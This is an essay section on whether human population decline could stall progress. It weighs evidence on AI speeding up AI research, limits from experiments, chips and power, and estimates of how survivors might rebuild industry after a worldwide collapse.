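AI companies are the first place to look for a change in the pace of research, since they use their own models most heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

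Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by forecasting that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. If they are right, the end of human population growth would matter very little for technology. But their forecast extends a recent acceleration that METR itself describes as uncertain, and the weak results on judgment are another reason to doubt the forecast.

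Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant acceleration overall and noted that people remained involved. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On November 29 the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he also credited this help for faster releases.

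The interview covered models released after the October report, so the situation may have changed. A company also has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in a newspaper. But both statements could be true of the same period. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to keep its pace, and AI could supply most of the extra effort without speeding up progress. The benefit would be an avoided slowdown, which is hard to measure.

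### Experiments, chips and power

Better reasoning does not make cells grow faster, so experiments can become the bottleneck as AI speeds up other parts of research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Automated laboratories can already do some chemistry, but experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

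This bottleneck matters for Bostrom's threshold because one of his criteria is a life expectancy above 500 years. Researchers can test drugs on mice in a few years or look for early signs of slower ageing, but directly confirming that a treatment lets people live to 150 would take decades, however many AI researchers worked on it. Such delays slow progress but don't cap it if machines can eventually run the experiments. If people must run them, a shrinking population would again limit progress.

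Human supervision could have the same effect. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu stressed that people will keep overseeing AI's work on its successors. If a person has to understand and approve every important step, the number of competent supervisors limits research even when AI does everything else. There are good safety reasons to accept that limit, at least for now.

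AI researchers also depend on chips, which wear out and go out of date. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. If production stopped and a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, only about a tenth would still work after ten years. In total, the chips would do at most as much work after production stopped as the full stock could do in about five years. A human population shrinking by 1 percent a year could do up to about 100 years' worth of work at its starting size.

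Electricity is a looser limit. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's supply in 2024, so they have room to grow, although power stations and grid connections take years to build. For AI research, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The finding also covers only a year, while populations shrink over centuries.

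A stall is therefore much less likely than Jones's model suggested in 2022, but it could become likely again. AI might stop improving before it can choose research questions or run experiments by itself. Governments might hold it below that point, as some proposed limits on AI could. War might destroy the chip factories, or a shrinking economy might have too few customers to pay for new ones, which already cost tens of billions of dollars each. In any of these cases, the number of human researchers would matter again. If that happened two centuries from now, there might be far fewer people than today, with little recent practice doing research without AI.

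## Rebuilding industry after a worldwide collapse

No collapse has yet struck every advanced society at once. After Rome fell, Britain relearned lost crafts from neighbours who still practised them, but survivors of a worldwide collapse would have only one another and whatever the old civilization left behind. Lewis Dartnell, a professor of science communication at the University of Westminster, wrote *The Knowledge* (2014) to guide such survivors. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher on global catastrophes, later estimated how likely survivors would be to rebuild industry and how long it would take. Dartnell supervised her work, so their views are not independent.

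Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* defines collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, water supply and effective government, failing at the same time for more than six months. Rodriguez thinks humanity would probably survive even if 99.99 percent of people died, which would leave about 800,000. Survivors would live in scattered groups, and humanity would go extinct only if every group died out. If eight million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of all 800 dying out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but a long nuclear winter would endanger many of them together.

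Most survivors would not need to reinvent farming. Between one and two billion people now live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez expects more than 50 million of them to be able to keep farming after a pandemic that killed half the population. Survivors would also have crops that earlier farmers took thousands of years to breed. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which Blanco and colleagues cite as an example of preparing for collapse, holds over a million seed samples.

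To be cautious, Rodriguez also considers survivors who have gone back to hunting and gathering. She expects they would resume farming within years if the climate allowed it, because people domesticated plants separately in many regions after the last ice age. That history suggests farming would return, but not within years, since by her own figure the separate domestications were spread over about 5,000 years. A quick return depends on someone still having domesticated seed.

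### Industry began only once

Industry may be much harder to rebuild than farming. In the recorded talk *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse* (2019), the philosopher Karim Jebari pointed out that many societies began farming independently, but only one industrialized without an example to copy. China and Bengal did not industrialize, though they had most of what historians usually consider necessary. Jebari concluded that survivors would probably recover farming, but that there is much less reason to expect them to recover industry.

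Rodriguez replies that industry spread too fast for other countries to develop it independently. By the eighteenth century, trade connected most of the world, so British machines reached other countries before they had time to invent their own.

A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose that five other regions could have industrialized on their own, and that British machinery took a century to reach them. If each had a 1 percent chance of industrializing in that century, the chance of a second independent start was about 5 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it was 41 percent. A single start is the more likely outcome in both cases, so the fact that only one occurred is weak evidence of how rare industrialization is.

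The long wait before 1700 is better evidence for Jebari's side. Five regions over 2,000 years had 100 region-centuries in which to industrialize. If the chance of industrializing was 10 percent in each region-century, the probability that it never happened would be about 1 in 38,000. With a 1 percent chance it would be 37 percent, and with 0.1 percent it would be 90 percent. The combined record therefore nearly rules out the 10 percent rate, which China's history alone could not do. The calculation assumes that the chance stayed the same, though it probably rose as people accumulated better tools and more knowledge.

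In a March 2026 paper, the economist Wim Naudé treats the Industrial Revolution as the result of six "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. If this is right, the chance of industrializing again depends heavily on how many steps survivors would have to repeat. Suppose each step has a 10 percent chance of happening in some long period. Survivors with one step left would have a 10 percent chance of completing it in that period, but the chance of completing all six in order would be roughly 0.1⁶/720, or about one in 700 million. Naudé assumes the number of steps, so the example only illustrates how much less the improbability of the first industrial revolution matters if survivors keep most of what led to it.

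### How long the delay might be

Historians disagree about how lucky Britain was, so Rodriguez makes two estimates. Both assume that a farming society has a constant chance of industrializing each year. If industrialization takes M years on average, the chance that it happens within t years is

1 − e^(−t/M).

In the more hopeful estimate, the average wait, M, is 10,000 years, about as long as farming societies historically took to industrialize. This gives a 90 percent chance that the wait lasts between 500 and 30,000 years. Rodriguez describes this estimate as an even chance of industrializing as early as Britain did, but her figures imply a 63 percent chance. An even chance would require an average wait of about 14,400 years. In the pessimistic estimate, Britain had only a 10 percent chance of industrializing as early as it did, and the average wait is about 90,000 years.

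She then asks how much faster or slower survivors would rebuild industry than the first industrial societies built it. A multiplier of 2 means twice as fast.

| What differs after a collapse | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover materials, less depleted resources | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
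| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All multiplied together | 2.7 | 90 |

Dividing the average waits by these totals gives a delay of 100 to 3,700 years in the hopeful case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one. Rodriguez's best guess in a podcast interview was a couple of thousand years at the longest (Wiblin and Harris 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*).

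Most of the acceleration comes from the multiplier for institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Her examples include property rights and the scientific method, and she notes that some institutions have lasted for centuries. But those institutions lasted in societies with governments and schools, and people reduced to foraging would have neither. Without this multiplier, the delays become 1,100 to 18,000 years and 10,000 to 165,000 years.

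The ranges also describe only the average wait, and the actual wait could be much longer. Survivors would have a 55 percent chance of still lacking industry after 20,000 years if the average were 33,000 years, but less than a half-percent chance if it were 3,700 years. Rodriguez's estimates therefore allow for both a fairly quick recovery and a stall long enough to be a problem for Bostrom's argument.

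She nevertheless thinks that survivors would very probably recover before dying out. If natural extinction takes E years on average and recovery takes R, the chance that recovery comes first is E/(E + R). Fossils of our genus, *Homo*, suggest that the yearly risk of natural extinction is below 1 in 870,000. If R is 30,000 years, that gives a 97 percent chance of recovery. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance would be 32 percent. The higher risk is an upper limit based on how long *Homo sapiens* alone has survived, so 97 percent is the more reasonable figure for natural dangers. It excludes dangers left by the old civilization, such as engineered diseases.

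Rodriguez wrote this analysis in 2019 and 2020. When she released it more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably wrong and that she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. *Climate change & longtermism* (Halstead 2022) argues that warming above 6 °C has become less likely and that even extreme warming would not destroy world agriculture. That is reassuring for a world with fertilizer, irrigation and trade, but survivors with hand tools would have fewer ways to adapt.

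### What survivors would inherit

Ruined cities would be good sources of metal. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Dartnell explains that even badly corroded steel is in effect a rich ore, so a society a thousand years later could smelt the remains of a skyscraper. Some finished objects would be more useful than the metal in them. Toolmakers took 200 to 300 years to produce the first precise metal screw threads, according to Rodriguez, but a survivor who found one long threaded screw could use it to cut many more.

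Ideas could save even more time. Dartnell's favourite example is the germ theory of disease. The Romans had glass and could have built a microscope, but they did not know there was anything to look for. Someone who knows that invisible organisms cause disease has a reason to grind a lens and boil drinking water. Dartnell once made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash, using a recipe from his book *The Knowledge*. Sequoyah likewise had to know that writing was possible before he could invent the Cherokee script.

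Books would preserve far more than anyone could remember. Rodriguez counts some 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. But books decay, and the delays she estimates are long. If half of those 80,000 libraries disappeared every century, about 78 would remain after 1,000 years and none after 3,700. If half disappeared every 300 years, the numbers would be about 7,900 and 16. Over the longer delays, books would be useful mainly if people kept copying them.

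Dartnell thinks libraries are also badly organized for rebuilding. Modern engineering texts describe current methods, which require pure chemicals and precise parts that readers today can buy. Survivors would need instructions for the many simpler steps that lead up to these methods, and Dartnell would like to see a much fuller guide than his own 300-page book. Written instructions also cannot replace practice, as Su Song's son found when he tried to rebuild his father's clock. Blanco and colleagues add that people in the distant future might not understand the language or symbols of any guide that survived.

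The number of skills lost would depend heavily on how many people died. If 1,000 people know a specialized skill and 99 percent of the world's population dies at random, about ten of them survive, and the chance of losing all of them is about 1 in 23,000. If 99.99 percent die, that chance is 90 percent. Rodriguez is somewhat reassured that the most useful knowledge is usually also the most widespread; many more people know about hygiene than about brain surgery, for example. This is less true of industry. As she acknowledges, no single person knows how to run a power grid, and ten surviving specialists on different continents could not combine what they know or easily find apprentices.

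### Coal that remains

People have already burned most of the fuel that was easiest to reach. Dartnell expects that survivors would struggle to find oil, but says there is still plenty of coal close to the surface. Rodriguez gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle Mine in Wyoming, an open pit that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850.

That mine uses enormous machines, so its output does not show how much people could dig by hand. Suppose miners had to clear three cubic metres of earth for each tonne of coal, and one worker with a shovel could clear five cubic metres a day. Uncovering as much coal as Britain produced in 1850, some 50 million tonnes, would then take 100,000 people working 300 days a year. Britain had about twice that many coal miners at the time, so shallow coal would be worth digging even without machines.

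Location and quality are bigger problems. Wyoming is far from the sea and from most people, and survivors in much of the world would have no open coal pit within reach. Distance from coal may have held back China's Yangzi Delta in the past. Wyoming coal can heat a boiler, but it does not make the hard coke that large blast furnaces need.

The total amount of coal is uncertain too. In *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016) note that energy forecasters once assumed reserves would last 300 years or more, but estimates of recoverable coal have since fallen by two-thirds. Official reserves are still roughly a trillion tonnes. If survivors could reach only 1 percent of that with simple tools, it would last them 200 years at Britain's 1850 rate. But the world now burns about nine billion tonnes a year, and mining companies take the shallow coal first. MacAskill has argued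 that leaving some for survivors is one more reason to stop using fossil fuels soon.

### Industry on wood

Dartnell also considered whether people could industrialize without coal. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* summarizes his answer as "maybe", with extreme difficulty. According to an extract from his essay in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), a society could get electricity by attaching generators to windmills and waterwheels, and later run electric trains. Solar panels need silicon so pure that only a society with advanced industry can make it. Heat for making iron, cement, brick and glass would be harder to produce than electricity. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but hardly enough for a blast furnace.

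Another difficulty is that early steam engines wasted so much fuel that they were worth using mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Dartnell asks whether, without cheap coal, anyone would have built enough of them to improve the design. Unlike the first engineers, survivors might have a drawing of a later engine, which could let them skip the worst designs if they could make cylinders that fit the pistons.

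Wood would be the best source of heat, and people can harvest it without killing the trees. Low-tech Magazine (2020) describes coppicing, in which foresters cut broad-leaved trees close to the ground and let new stems grow from the stump. A hectare of coppice yields as much energy a year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal, according to the excerpt of Dartnell's essay reposted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016). Britain would have needed 5 to 10 million hectares of coppice to replace its coal in 1850, or about a fifth to two-fifths of the island. By 1900 it mined some 230 million tonnes a year, and replacing that would have taken one to two times the island's area. Fuelling furnaces with charcoal would take even more land, because turning wood into charcoal wastes about half its energy.

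A collapse would free a lot of land. If 800 million people survived and farmed a third of the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, the rest could in principle supply wood equivalent to 6 to 12 tonnes of coal per person each year. Britain mined 2.4 tonnes per person in 1850. Much of that land would be too dry or too remote, but even a quarter of it would be enough for early industry. Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two without anyone planting them.

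As the population recovered, farms and woodland would compete for land again, as they did in England under Elizabeth I. Rodriguez estimates that a population growing at the rate of early farming societies would make up a 90 percent loss in about 240 years, which implies growth of nearly 1 percent a year. The average between the start of farming and 1700 was closer to 0.04 percent, and at that rate recovery would take more than 5,000 years. Survivors with empty land and some knowledge of hygiene could grow in number much faster than that. Slower growth would give them more time to industrialize using wood, but there would be fewer people to invent things.

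Brazil has the largest modern charcoal iron industry. It uses charcoal to make about 30 percent of its pig iron, the crude iron used to make steel, compared with less than 1 percent worldwide, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Sustainable charcoal*. A study for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, estimated that ironworks in the Carajás region used 12 million cubic metres of wood a year. A modern charcoal furnace needs roughly six cubic metres per tonne of iron, so that much wood would make about two million tonnes, close to Britain's output in 1850.

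Supplying Carajás with charcoal from natural forest meant clearing around 200,000 hectares every year. Fast-growing eucalyptus yields about 40 cubic metres of wood per hectare a year, so a plantation of 300,000 hectares could have supplied the same amount indefinitely. But plantation owners must be able to wait several years for the first harvest, and cutting wild forest is cheaper at first. The World Economic Forum (2015) reported research showing that Brazil's switch from coal to charcoal had caused significant deforestation and increased the steel industry's emissions.

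Brazilian foresters also have trucks, chainsaws and fertilizer, all made by an economy that burns oil. Their plantations show that charcoal can make iron on an industrial scale, but not that a society could build such an industry without oil or coal. Still, a small population could obtain enough land and wood. Lack of fuel would probably keep industry small and slow its growth for centuries, but losing the knowledge of how to build it would be a more serious obstacle.

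### Running the Ouroboros future by hand

The collapse-and-recovery simulation by Blanco and colleagues treats fuel, metal and everything else a society uses up as a single stock of resources. Technology starts at a level of 1.

In the Ouroboros future, technology rises by 0.0015 in every active year, and 60 percent of it survives each collapse. Society uses 1.3 units a year from a stock of 800, and 35 percent of the stock returns 70 years after a collapse.

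| Year | What happens | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Growth begins | 1.00 |
| 615 | Resources run out | 1.92, falling to 1.15 |
| 685 | Growth resumes with 280 units | 1.15 |
| 900 | Resources run out again | 1.48, falling to 0.89 |
| 970 | Growth resumes | 0.89 |
| 1000 | The simulation ends | 0.93 |

A thousand years of growth and recovery thus leave this society with slightly less technology than it started with. If the cycle continued, things would get worse before they settled. Each later period of growth adds 0.32, so the highest level, P, eventually satisfies

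P = 0.6P + 0.32,

which gives about 0.81. Technology would then swing between 0.48 and 0.81 of its starting level for as long as the pattern lasted. This would be both a regress and a stall, since society would never get back to where it began.

The other futures vary widely. Resources run out in some of them, while disasters cause most of the collapses in others.

| Future | Years the first stock lasts | Yearly risk of disaster | Share of stock that returns | Average collapses in 1,000 years |
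|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 333 | 0.3% | 15% | Nearly 10 |
| Wild West | 467 | 0.1% | 10% | 5 or more |
| Golden Age | No limit | None | All | 0 |
| Living with the Land | 240 | None | 10% | 6.6 |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 | 0.05% | 80% | 0 in two-thirds of runs |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 | 0.5% | 25% | 4.5 |
| Restoration | 267 | 0.1% | 20% | 7.5 |
| Ouroboros | 615 | None | 35% | 2 |
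| Deus Ex Machina | 692 | None | 35% | 1.5 |
| Out of Eden | No limit | None | All | 0 |

The Wild West figure comes from running its settings by hand without disasters. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapse because they are assumed to use no resources and face no disasters, so their stability follows from those assumptions.

Blanco and colleagues mainly measure the share of time that a society is active, which ranges from 38 percent in the Living with the Land scenario to 100 percent. This share usually depends most on how fast the society uses resources and what fraction of them returns. Small changes in either can have a large effect near certain thresholds and almost none elsewhere. In the Sword of Damocles scenario, the risk of disaster matters more.

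The share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on these results, but only because a society counts as active whenever it has resources, however primitive its tools. Ouroboros is active 87 percent of the time, yet its technology still declines. The surviving share strongly affects the level of technology. If 90 percent survived each collapse instead of 60 percent, the long-run peak would rise from 0.81 to 3.2.

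The assumption of linear growth matters just as much. In real economies, better technology has usually helped people to improve it further. If technology in the Ouroboros future grew by a constant percentage, any rate above about 0.24 percent a year would make each peak higher than the last, despite the loss of 40 percent in each collapse. Modern economies grow far faster than that, but most farming societies probably grew more slowly. Whether the model produces permanent regress or steady progress therefore depends on an assumption that Blanco and colleagues acknowledge they made for simplicity.

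The model also treats the stock of resources as independent of technology, although a society that learned to use sunlight or nuclear fusion would have much more to draw on. The other settings come from structured guesses about how different governments would cope with a crisis. The ten futures that Blanco and colleagues simulate assume that people neither die out nor leave the solar system, so the simulation cannot test whether a cycle would last.

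### Whether each recovery would be harder than the last

In the simulation, every recovery starts with the same stock. Rodriguez thinks the world has enough natural resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less confident that it has enough for many recoveries.

Repeated collapses would deplete some resources much faster than others. Suppose survivors could reach 10 billion tonnes of coal, and each civilization burned half of what was left. After seven cycles, only 78 million tonnes would remain, less than two years' supply at Britain's 1850 rate. Metal would last much longer because people can reuse it. If each cycle lost a tenth of it to rust and scattering, 48 percent would remain after seven cycles. Sulphur and phosphorus fall in between. Miners have already taken most of the sulphur from easily accessible volcanic deposits, but survivors could extract it from pyrite,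 a common mineral. Most of the phosphorus in fertilizer washes away, though crushed bones could supply small farms.

Knowledge could make later recoveries easier. The second civilization to rebuild would have the ruins of both ours and the first rebuilt one to study, and perhaps an account of how the first recovered. It might also have better crops and already know how to industrialize on wood. If the first had used charcoal and water power, the second would find about as much coal as the first did. The present civilization would then have caused the greatest loss of fuel, and recovery would not keep getting harder with each later collapse, as it would have to for endless cycling to be likely.

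Recovery also depends on what caused the collapse. A pandemic would leave libraries and machines intact, while a nuclear war would destroy many of them. A gap of several thousand years before rebuilding began would let forests and soils recover, and much of the extra carbon dioxide would leave the air. But books would rot and machines would be buried in that time, so the people rebuilding might have more wood and less knowledge of what to build.
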